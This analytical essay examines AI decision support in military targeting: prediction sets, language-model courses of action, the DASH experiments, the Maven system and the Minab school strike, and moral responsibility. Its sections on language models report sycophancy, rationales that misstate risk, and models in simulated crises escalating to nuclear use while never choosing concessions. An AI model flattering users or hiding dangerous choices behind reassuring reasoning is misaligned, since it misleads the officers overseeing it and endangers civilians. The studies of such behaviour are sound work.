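Identifying vehicles is the best candidate, since an army can photograph vehicles it already knows. But an enemy has a strong reason to make its vehicles look different from those pictures. True coverage might then drop from 90% to 60% without any visible change on the screen. Every picture in the experiment also belonged to one of the 16 categories, whereas a list of military vehicles will not include a school bus, so an operator who has to choose from that list will misidentify every school bus.

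Conformal prediction can also give a range for a number, such as 4 to 15 people in a building. An army could calibrate these ranges by counting people in buildings it watches but does not attack. If it used only the buildings it struck, it would learn least about those where a high estimate had stopped the attack.

Calibrating a system to predict membership of an armed group is much harder. As with Lavender, people may dispute the definition of a member, and the army seldom learns who actually was one. If designers calibrated the system on intelligence files, 90% coverage would mean only that its lists usually matched the files.

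The wildfire researchers could compare the results of many games at each value of ε, but an army sees only the outcome of the plan it chose. It could score the alternatives in a simulation, but the value of ε that works best there might not work best in a real war.

No later event shows whether a commander's judgement of proportionality was right. Designers could build a list from past approvals, but it would predict what commanders usually approve, and they may have approved unlawful attacks.

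Low error rates are hard to demonstrate for rare cases, even when the correct answers are known. Li and Yu had only 42 images of squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, in their test data for harmful actions. Their system made no serious errors on them, but because they were testing many policies at once, the true error rate could still have been as high as 21.6%. Even testing a single policy at the usual 95% confidence would take 59 cases without an error to show that the rate was below 5%. An army that wants the same assurance about ambulances or field hospitals would need at least as many confirmed examples, from conditions like those where it will use the system.

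Players in the wildfire game also had to put out a tile at every step, whereas an officer may be right to attack nothing. Software that wrongly blocks an attack may cost the army an opportunity, but if it removes the choice to hold fire, civilians may die because the officer had to pick something. The evidence for binding lists is therefore more relevant to software that blocks certain attacks, as aircraft systems block certain pilot actions, than to a list from which an officer must choose a target. Armed forces say their officers can reject any suggestion, but an officer under pressure to supply targets may find a list binding in practice. He would then be restricted as the players were, but without a tested figure for how often the list omits the right answer.

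## What happens when language models write the options

The ambulance software picked from 23 existing vehicles, so an inspector could list the twenty it left out. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, writes text piece by piece by predicting what is likely to come next. When officers ask one for courses of action and it writes three plans, they have no complete list of the plans it could have written, so they can't see what it left out.

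Wood and colleagues note that suppliers also advertise language models for writing briefings, draft reports and explanations. The same model may therefore write the plans, the comparison between them and the argument for one of them. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, the Maven Smart System reportedly includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

### From the request to the first draft

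Rosen and Anderson-Samways give an example in which an analyst selects a target and asks for strike options, and the system pairs available aircraft or other platforms with munitions. When the target prepares to move, she asks for new options that use only what is already in the area. The revised plan has a larger blast radius, which the system reports along with a new estimate of civilian harm. The system works as it should here, and the officers can weigh the added harm against the chance that the target escapes. But by limiting her request to what was already in the area, the analyst also ruled out waiting for a smaller munition.

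The wording can exclude much more than that. Suppose an army wants to keep an enemy convoy from reaching a town, and a staff officer types, "Give me three options for striking the bridge." The model will probably give her three ways to strike it. If she had asked for ways to delay the convoy, the model might have suggested blocking the road beyond the bridge.

The model also needs facts about the area. In a common design, called retrieval, software searches the army's files for the passages that best match the request and adds them to the model's input. If the software adds ten passages and a report that families cross the bridge to reach a clinic ranks eleventh, the model writes its plans without that report, and the plans will look just as complete. The search may rank the report low because its author wrote "river crossing" instead of "bridge".

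### Drafts that resemble each other

Three plans are of little use if they are versions of the same idea. Suppose the model proposes an air strike in 80% of its drafts and a roadblock in 5%. If the officer requests three drafts separately, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that all three are air strikes and a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) that at least one is a roadblock. The chance of a roadblock rises to 40% with ten drafts, and it takes 59 to reach 95%. Requesting all three plans at once may help, because the model's earlier drafts influence the later ones, but the plans may still differ only in the weapon or the hour of attack.

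Asking a second model may not add much variety either. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Military plans have to fit a map and a list of forces, so they may vary more or less than metaphors do.

### Comparing the drafts

If a language model ranks the drafts, their order in its input can affect the result. Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked models to choose the better of two answers, then swapped the answers and asked again. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. Both answers came from the same model, so they were often about equally good, and an inconsistent verdict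 did little harm. But three similar plans are also close in quality. The models tested are long out of date, but anyone who relies on a newer model's ranking can reorder the plans and see whether the ranking changes.

The form of a comparison can affect how much people search for themselves. In *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, Quan and Chin (2026) ran two experiments with 54 people each. Participants uncovered facts about two options one at a time, took notes, and could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o-mini to summarise their notes. They chose more accurately and felt more confident with the assistant, especially when the value of further searching was hard to predict. Detailed summaries encouraged them to explore more, while summaries of the main point seemed to reduce unnecessary searching. A short comparison may therefore save a commander time,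 but she may also stop searching before she learns about the clinic. In the experiments, the assistant summarised only facts that participants had found and noted themselves, whereas a military system would also select the facts.

### Agreement with the user

A commander's request often reveals which plan they already prefer. Language models tend to produce answers that users want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a decision-support system might understate civilian harm when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. They present this as a plausible risk based on experiments with advanced models, rather than one measured in military use.

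In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro mathematical and medical questions, then disputed their answers. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases. Most of these changes corrected a wrong answer, but in about 15% of cases the model switched to a wrong one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of its release because it had made the model too agreeable.

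Unlike a mathematical answer, a ranking of plans may have no correct version to check it against. If a model moves the commander's favourite plan from second place to first after she objects, the change does not prove sycophancy, because her objection may contain good information, such as news that a road has flooded. A better test is whether the ranking changes when she states only a preference and adds no facts.

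Finally, the model writes a rationale for its recommendation. It can write a fluent case for a weak plan or a strong one, and the rationale does not necessarily describe how the model arrived at the plan. If the search missed the report about the clinic, the rationale will probably also omit the clinic and may call the risk to civilians low.

### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force compared plans from software with plans from its own staff in three experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Companies and a military team built AI tools for the experiments, usually within two weeks, and air battle managers tested them in simulated combat. The Air Force did not name the companies or say which tools used language models, so the results are about machine-generated options in general.

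| Round | Task | Speed and number of options | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions | Error rates about equal |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons to a target | Ten plans in about 8 seconds, against three in about 16 minutes | Officially about equal, but some machine plans were not viable |
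| DASH-3, September 2025 | Write full courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for staff |

Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that battle managers in the first round worked without the tools and then with them, on similar but not identical scenarios. Practice may explain some of the sevenfold improvement, but probably not all of it.

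The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* describes the second round as a success in which AI tools produced 30 times as many options as human teams, with comparable accuracy. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, so a person with three minutes per problem would have 0.6 seconds to read each solution. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that the tools could rank their solutions by the commander's intent. With so many solutions, this ranking largely determines which ones a person considers. The software often gave reasons for its ranking, which made battle managers more confident, but that confidence is useful only if the reasons are good.

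Generating more options also produces more bad ones. One company's tool produced valid recommendations about 70% of the time. At that rate, 300 options would include about 90 invalid ones. The Air Force said a single correction to the algorithm would have raised the valid share above 90%.

Major General Robert Claude, who has no connection with the AI model, was more cautious. He told reporters that the machine plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives the example of a tool that proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. A reviewer needs expertise to spot such a mistake, because the plan otherwise looks sensible. The general blamed the short development time and, according to The War Zone's *Air Force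 AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, expected later versions to take such factors into account.

His remarks and the official figures may both be right, because matching human accuracy is a low standard if the humans make many mistakes, as they did in the third round. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that evaluators considered only 48% of the human plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 97% for the best tool. Henley also reports that organisers saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant outputs).

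The gap is large, but the conditions favoured that tool. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, told Breaking Defense that the tool's developers had converted every spreadsheet and document in the briefing into a form it could use (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). The organisers had deliberately put the staff under stress and given them problems outside their training. Comparing the best of several tools with staff in general also favours the tools. The simulation did not fully include weather, the source of the general's example in the second round, so people introduced its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed.

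However, staffs in wartime do face unfamiliar problems and have too much to read. The people and the tools both received about 20 pages of background, and the people often forgot or misremembered it while the best tools did not. This is an advantage for software, even if a rested staff working on familiar problems would have scored well above 48%. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

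In May 2026 the Air Force linked three AI tools: one to identify objects, one to match them with weapons or other capabilities, and one to write courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes a captain whose team completed five or six tasks in the time one had taken before. Errors in one tool can carry into the next. If each tool handled 90% of cases correctly and their errors were independent, the chain would get about 73% right.

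The Air Force has since turned to ambiguous problems, which Ohlund says have "no perfect answer" in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. Henley gives no viability figures for this round. For ambiguous problems, such figures would show only that a plan could be carried out, not that it was the best choice or worth the harm it would cause.

### Options that staff would have missed

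The same experiments offer evidence that software can widen a person's choices. A sergeant in the second round told DefenseScoop that when he needed to investigate something, he automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. He said he had not been trained to make full use of the other services' equipment, and he thought the tools were meant to suggest options people would not otherwise have considered.

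Language models have had a similar effect on private decisions. In *Supporting AI-Augmented Meta-Decision Making with InDecision*, Castañeda, Mindel and colleagues (2025) tested a tool in which a language model writes eight options and the user narrows them to three. The 11 participants used it for important decisions from their own lives. They quickly rejected unrealistic suggestions, but many were surprised by relevant options they had not considered. Some who had seen only two choices found options that combined the advantages of both. The researchers designed the tool themselves and did not measure whether it improved anyone's decisions.

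A new option takes the staff little time to consider if they can recognise a bad one quickly, as these participants could. As with prediction sets, the benefit is clearest when people write their own list first. A lieutenant in the third DASH round instead described the machine's plans as a "solid starting point". Starting from those plans saves more time, but the staff then begin with the model's framing of the problem.

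### Simulated nuclear crises

A plan can be workable and still start a wider war. To study this risk, researchers have had language models play national leaders in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in conflicts among eight imaginary countries. All five escalated to some degree, often in ways that were hard to predict.

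In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, both models assessed the crisis, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive action.

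Claude's side used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini's in 79% and GPT-5.2's in 64%. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing, although the list of actions always included them. Offering a model a peaceful option therefore does not ensure that it will ever recommend it.

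GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in all games with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. The 17% also appears to be a single game out of six. Still, planners should not assume that a model that advises caution in an open-ended crisis will do the same when told that only an hour is left.

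The models' written reasoning did not reliably show how dangerous their choices were. GPT-5.2 described an expanded nuclear campaign as "controlled" and "strictly limited" to military targets. In another game, Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks" but escalated to strategic nuclear threats on the same turn. An officer who read only the explanation might take that admission as a sign of restraint.

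These results do not show how a model would advise a real staff. The models played leaders whose descriptions included traits such as a high tolerance for risk, and every game ended with a winner, which gave them little reason to concede. They also chose actions themselves, with no officers who could reject a plan or ask for another. Payne's study did not have people play the same games, though it cites a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

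Users may also be able to change this behaviour. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical interventions substantially reduced escalation in an earlier study's wargame. This is encouraging for staffs that know to use them, but it also confirms that the advice depends heavily on the model's instructions. To learn how such advice affects real decisions, researchers would have to give experienced staffs the same crisis with and without a model's plans, and record which options they added, rejected or never discussed.

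## The Maven Smart System and the strike on the school in Minab

Unlike the prototypes in the DASH experiments, the Maven Smart System is available to every branch of the US armed forces. Planners used it to prepare strikes for the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. On the first day, US missiles destroyed an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Officials and journalists have since described in unusual detail how a wrong database entry led to the strike on the school.

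### What Maven shows its users

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme that used software to search drone footage for objects. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the project aimed to merge live data from drones, radar, satellites and text so that forces could detect threats, study people's routines and track targets faster. Airwars, a London-based group that tracks civilian harm in war, published the article on its website. Google was the project's first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests, and the software company Palantir replaced it.

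The project produced computer-vision models, trained on large amounts of drone and satellite imagery, that mark objects such as vehicles in new images. It also produced the Maven Smart System, Palantir's program for showing those marks and much other information on a single screen.

The system can merge more than 150 data sources, according to *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*, an article on the Slovenian news site 24ur. It can nominate targets from the merged data and the marked objects. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that it also helps staff set priorities for hitting a target, including the fuel and munitions they will need. It proposes which weapon to use on which target and builds these pairings into courses of action. Staff do all this by clicking and dragging in one program, which cuts hours or days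 of work to minutes.

At each of these steps, people assume the previous one was right. An officer comparing munitions has usually stopped asking whether the place is a target, and when all the steps are done in a single program, the file may never reach a colleague in another office who would ask again.

### Reported speed and accuracy

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, said Maven could make 1,000 targeting recommendations in an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield", according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. That is one every 3.6 seconds. His wording suggests that some recommendations are to leave a target alone. The figure does not show how many recommendations a person examined.

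In February 2024, Katrina Manson reported in Bloomberg that a targeting officer in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps said he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. He described agreeing with the software as "Accept. Accept. Accept."

His rate allows 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. That may be enough to recognise a tank in a clear picture, but it is too short to find out whether a building's use has changed since the last photograph. Keeping up with 1,000 recommendations an hour would take 13 officers at his speed and 34 at the older one. As with any approval figure, his speed alone doesn't show that he was careless.

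The accuracy figures are older and vaguer. The same Bloomberg article reported that soldiers in the corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, and Maven about 60%. US officials told Bloomberg that accuracy can fall below 30% in desert like that of western Iraq, where weather quickly changes the landscape, and that snow, dense foliage and decoys also cause problems. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), citing Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that the first models' accuracy was below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and at times below 10%.

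These reports don't specify whether "accuracy" means precision or sensitivity. A model that finds 30% of the tanks and marks nothing else misses most targets but raises no false alarms. If 70% of a model's marks are wrong, a hurried officer has many chances to approve a mistake. The figures also measure the identification of objects in images, so they are a poor measure of the quality of a nominated target, which may depend on intelligence files that images can't verify.

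Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign against Iran. In March 2026, he said that AI tools had cut work from hours or days to seconds, and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (Newswav, *Old intelligence and AI*). Six months later, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control over such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

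### What Claude did in Maven

Reports conflict on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, contributed to the Iran campaign. Some say it ranked targets, while others say it did not directly create them. Albergotti describes a narrower role, quickly scanning relevant documents and summarising them for Maven, and adds that language models were far from being able to make targeting decisions.

Some of the disagreement may come from treating Maven and Claude as the same system. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cites a March Washington Post report that Maven was generating and prioritising targets. Maven contains several kinds of AI, so this doesn't show which of them produced the ranking. The two claims about Claude are also compatible, since a model can rank targets that somebody else put on the list.

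Even a model that only writes summaries can influence the ranking. If it cuts a ten-page file on a compound to five lines and drops the sentence about a new wall, a planner who reads only the summary will rank the compound as if the wall did not exist. There is no public evidence that this happened at Minab.

It is unclear whether Claude is still part of Maven. Anthropic demanded that the Pentagon not use its products for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration responded by calling the company a "supply chain risk".

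### How the school stayed on the target list

The Shajarah Tayyebeh school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. US intelligence had classified the compound as a military facility, and the main database for choosing targets still described the school's site that way in 2026.

The changes at the site were visible in satellite images. A Bloomberg investigation, summarised in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, found that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that Amnesty International dates the wall to between 2013 and 2016. The school also had a website and was labelled on Google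 Maps, and Reuters found it in a list of Iranian businesses.

In 2019, at least one American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. Bloomberg reported that the analyst noted modifications to the site. A US official told the Associated Press (AP) that the analyst had identified the building as a school, but that the discovery did not spread widely enough among the agencies and military staffs involved (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, The Philadelphia Inquirer). If the official is right, the military already had a record that the building was a school, but stored it where target planners would not find it.

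The New York Times reported in June that targeting staff had used satellite images that were seven years old and did not show the school. But images that old would date from about 2019, when the walls and the playground were already there. The images may have been older than reported, or too coarse to show the markings. The staff may also have mistaken the school in the images for a military compound because the database already labeled it as one.

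The Pentagon keeps separate "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals, mosques and other protected places, and one of these should have protected the building. Wes Bryant, who worked from 2024 at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the AP that people there knew the list was out of date. The centre was updating it until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the centre's staff.

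According to the 24ur article, staff loaded the site into Maven along with many other potential targets. On this account, people had put the building on a list years earlier and it entered the system with the wrong label, so the software did not pick the school out of the data.

### The days before the strike

Most targets on the first day of a planned war are deliberate targets, which staff select in advance. The former military leaders whom Albergotti interviewed thought the Minab compound had probably come from a list that the US compiled over decades. Centcom maintains this list, and military lawyers examine it. Reviewers normally look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. If they see anything odd, they can ask for computer vision to compare new and old satellite images of the site. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab.

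There was little time for such checks. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise targets (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

The Pentagon had also cut a civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the site, according to *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Russian-language summary of Bloomberg's findings. At half an hour per target, one person would need more than 62 working days to review 1,000 targets, compared with a little over six for ten people.

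Some Centcom staff relied on Maven to make up for this. According to the officials cited by Hindustan Times, these staff expected the system to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The 24ur article notes that it isn't clear why they expected this.

This expectation does the most damage when no warning appears. Suppose that ten of 1,000 targets rest on outdated intelligence. If the software catches nine of them, only one bad target remains without a warning, so any target without one is very likely to be sound. If the software doesn't check for outdated intelligence at all, all ten remain, and the absence of a warning is no evidence that a target is sound. The officer sees the same screen in both cases. If she takes the absence of a warning as a sign that the target is sound, she makes an error of omission.

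### The strike and its victims

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 in the morning on 28 February, a school day, and teachers in Minab called parents to collect their children early. According to the AP, one father picked up his ten-year-old son and offered two young relatives a lift, but they said their own father was coming. He heard the explosions ten minutes after driving away with his son.

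Officials cited by Bloomberg said that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school building and its grounds. The AP could not verify how many munitions struck the school, but its analysis of satellite images found damage to at least five buildings in the compound.

Estimates of the death toll range from 157 to at least 175. The firmest figure is 157, because Airwars spent months checking identities and named each of those victims. They include 123 children aged 13 or younger, 26 members of staff and five parents who had lost a child in the attack. Airwars puts the full toll between 157 and 168, with 95 to 111 people injured. Livingstone gives at least 168 dead, citing UN and Iranian officials. Iranian state media gave the highest figure, at least 175, in the first two weeks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026).

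### Explanations from officials and from Palantir

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September 2026 described an accumulation of smaller failures, including over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence, compressed planning and cuts to civilian protection. They did not claim that AI had chosen the school by itself. They took part in the inquiry, so they are well placed to know, but they are anonymous and could share only part of what it found.

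In March, former military officials and others familiar with the campaign had told Semafor that they blamed the people who gather intelligence, read satellite photographs and build target lists. They thought AI was unlikely to have made this mistake, because a closer look at the images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school, and software can search far more than people can.

That argument shows what software could have done if someone had set it to search. The planners already had advanced software, but the school was still on the list when the missiles were launched. Semafor's sources also spoke six months before the inquiry's findings on AI became known.

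Their main point still holds. The wrong label survived for years on a list that staff and lawyers could review in peacetime, so Maven and the rush in February can explain why nobody removed it in the last days, but not how it got there. The two accounts are closer than they look, since it was people who relied too heavily on the software. They differ mainly over whether to call this a human failure or a failure of a system that includes both people and software.

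Hindustan Times reports that Palantir says it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that nothing shows that its software caused the error. The first part of this defence fits the known facts, because the error came from a government database. After the attack, however, the company built new tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target for anything that should rule it out and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The Centcom staff had expected the system to do something close to this already.

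The new tools suggest that such a check was technically possible and that Maven either lacked it or had only a weaker version. They do not prove that Palantir had promised the check before the strike, or that it was negligent to leave it out. Whether the staff had good reason to count on the check depends on what their training and the system's documentation covered, and neither is public.

In November, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cited former officials who said the AI systems had largely performed as programmed, but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. By then, it was known that 13,000 targets had been struck in the war's first month. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said forces were using targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He thought leaders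 had confused speed and scale with victory.

An increase in strikes can kill more civilians even if software makes each strike safer. An army that hits 1,000 targets and is wrong about 1% of them makes ten mistakes. If better software halves the error rate and allows the army to hit 3,000 targets, the army makes 15. Advocates' claim that accuracy has improved and critics' claim that more civilians are dying can therefore both be true. Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars and expects the public to judge deaths from automation more harshly than deaths from human error, even if automation proves safer overall.

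### The unpublished investigation

The Pentagon opened its full investigation in March. Officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for several months. Meanwhile, the military also delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

In mid-October, advisers to Hegseth were planning to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was ongoing. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft has similar language. The elections were on 3 November, and by late November the Pentagon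 had apparently not released the report.

The delay is long by recent standards. After a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and describe what had gone wrong. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility for the Minab strike, although UN investigators found reasonable grounds to call it a war crime. President Trump said in the summer that he did not think the US had carried out the strike.

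A full report could settle much of the argument about Maven. The system's records might show what appeared on the screen for this site, when the underlying intelligence was last updated, whether that date was visible, and who opened the file and for how long. If the date was displayed and nobody read it, the fault lies mainly with the review, but Palantir's display deserves more of the attention if an officer had to open three menus to find the date.

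### Maven's first strikes

People had mislabelled the building struck in Minab, whereas in an earlier strike in Syria, Maven found a target that human observers had missed. One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most surveillance was trained on the compound, but Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle some 300 metres away, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

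A man named Barakat later told the US broadcaster NPR that he was in the vehicle with two friends, on the way home from work at an olive press. The strike killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results. Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, in Manson's book.

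If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle that people had overlooked, as its designers intended. But a mark around a vehicle doesn't show who is inside, and a commander in the middle of a raid had little time to find out. Without the mark, the vehicle would probably not have become a possible target. If it had carried fighters coming to help al-Baghdadi, the same detection might have saved American lives.

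Shabibi tells this story in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, an analysis that Airwars produced with the news outlet The Intercept, which published it on 18 November 2026. The analysis then compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. The table gives the figures as Bot Mutiny relays them, along with deaths per strike calculated from those figures.

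| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19. The change in the last row, from about nine strikes out of 64 to a little over 30 out of 153, could easily be due to chance.

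Other things changed at about the same time. The Intercept (2020) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities in March 2017. This removed a rule that required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Each of these changes could raise both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even if software had no effect. The 2026 article acknowledges these factors and notes that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

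The looser rules applied for about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes strikes under both sets of rules. It would be better to compare only those nine months with the period after December 2017, because the main rule was the same in both. If strikes and deaths had already jumped in the spring of 2017, the new policy would be a more likely cause than Maven. Changes in the fighting could still distort this comparison, and nine months may contain too few strikes to judge.

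The records also have limits. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several armed forces operate in Somalia, so Airwars' broad criteria may attribute other countries' strikes to the United States. Another organisation gathered much of the data from before 2019. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, a page archived in 2025, gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths for the entire campaign since 2007, counting only incidents with fair or confirmed reporting. The two periods in the table add up to 104 deaths, so they probably include weaker reports. The US military has confirmed only five civilian deaths over the whole campaign.

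The comparison therefore can't show that Maven caused more civilian deaths. It also doesn't support the claim that Maven made strikes in Somalia more precise, and Shabibi is right that advocates have offered no evidence for that claim. But the lack of evidence doesn't disprove it. Deaths per strike might have risen further under the looser rules without the software, or the early models may have been too unreliable to affect many strikes.

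A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. The company could support that claim with error rates for strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, if the Pentagon let it publish them. There is very little public evidence about individual strikes. In 2024 Centcom's chief technology officer said machine learning had helped identify targets for a set of strikes in Iraq. Airwars describes this as the first such statement by the US military. The Pentagon later admitted that those strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

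## Who is morally responsible for a choice from a prepared list

Many people contributed to the strike on the school in Minab, from those who left the wrong label in the database to whoever approved the target. Palantir denies responsibility for the data. Until the Pentagon publishes its investigation, outsiders cannot say how much blame each contributor deserves, but moral philosophy can help identify which facts matter to that judgment.

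### Control and knowledge

Most philosophers hold that a person deserves blame for a harmful act only if she had control over it and knew what it involved. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who injects the wrong drug from a mislabelled bottle lacks knowledge. The nurse's ignorance excuses her only if she had no good reason to check the bottle. Otherwise it is culpable, meaning she should have known better.

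Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that a responsible person must be able to choose from "a suitable set of available alternative actions". A filter can remove suitable alternatives without the operator's knowledge. This weakens two conditions for her responsibility, control and knowledge, because she cannot choose the removed options and may wrongly believe that the best one on her screen is the best there is.

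Ranking mainly affects what people know about their options. The option in 40th place is still available, but an analyst who runs out of time at the 30th knows nothing about it. If she had time to read further and stopped at the third, her ignorance is her own fault. An operator can still reject a recommendation, so she has a poor excuse for following a bad one if she could have checked it, and a better excuse if a countdown left her no time to check.

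Some kinds of influence can excuse a person altogether. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, draw on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible only for decisions that are really their own. Brainwashing, subliminal persuasion and "strong nudging" can all keep a decision from being a person's own. A green button is a weak nudge for a dispatcher with a minute to spare, but pressure from colleagues can make it stronger. Klaus warns in *Transcending weapon systems* that once software sets a fast pace, staff who slow down to check its results may face peer pressure or even bullying.

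### An officer and three lists

Suppose an officer has to destroy a truck full of rockets parked in a village. Its crew intends to fire the rockets at a town that night. Her software lists five plans, all equally likely to work.

In the first version, each plan would kill between zero and two civilians. The officer picks one that would kill two, because it needs less paperwork.

In version two, the plans on the list would kill between eight and 20 civilians, and the officer picks the one that would kill eight. A sixth plan is to wait for the truck to leave, which an intercepted message says it will do in 40 minutes, along an empty road where a strike would harm no civilians. The software has the message, but its filter removes any plan that takes longer than 30 minutes. The officer has not seen the message and cannot inspect or change the filter.

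Version three is the same, except that a menu would have shown her the removed plans. Her training didn't cover the time limit, and she has no reason to think the lists leave anything out.

| | Version one | Version two | Version three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected civilian deaths under her plan | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Expected deaths under the best plan shown | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Could she have chosen a harmless plan? | Yes | No | Yes |
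| Did she know of it, or should she have known? | Yes | No | No |

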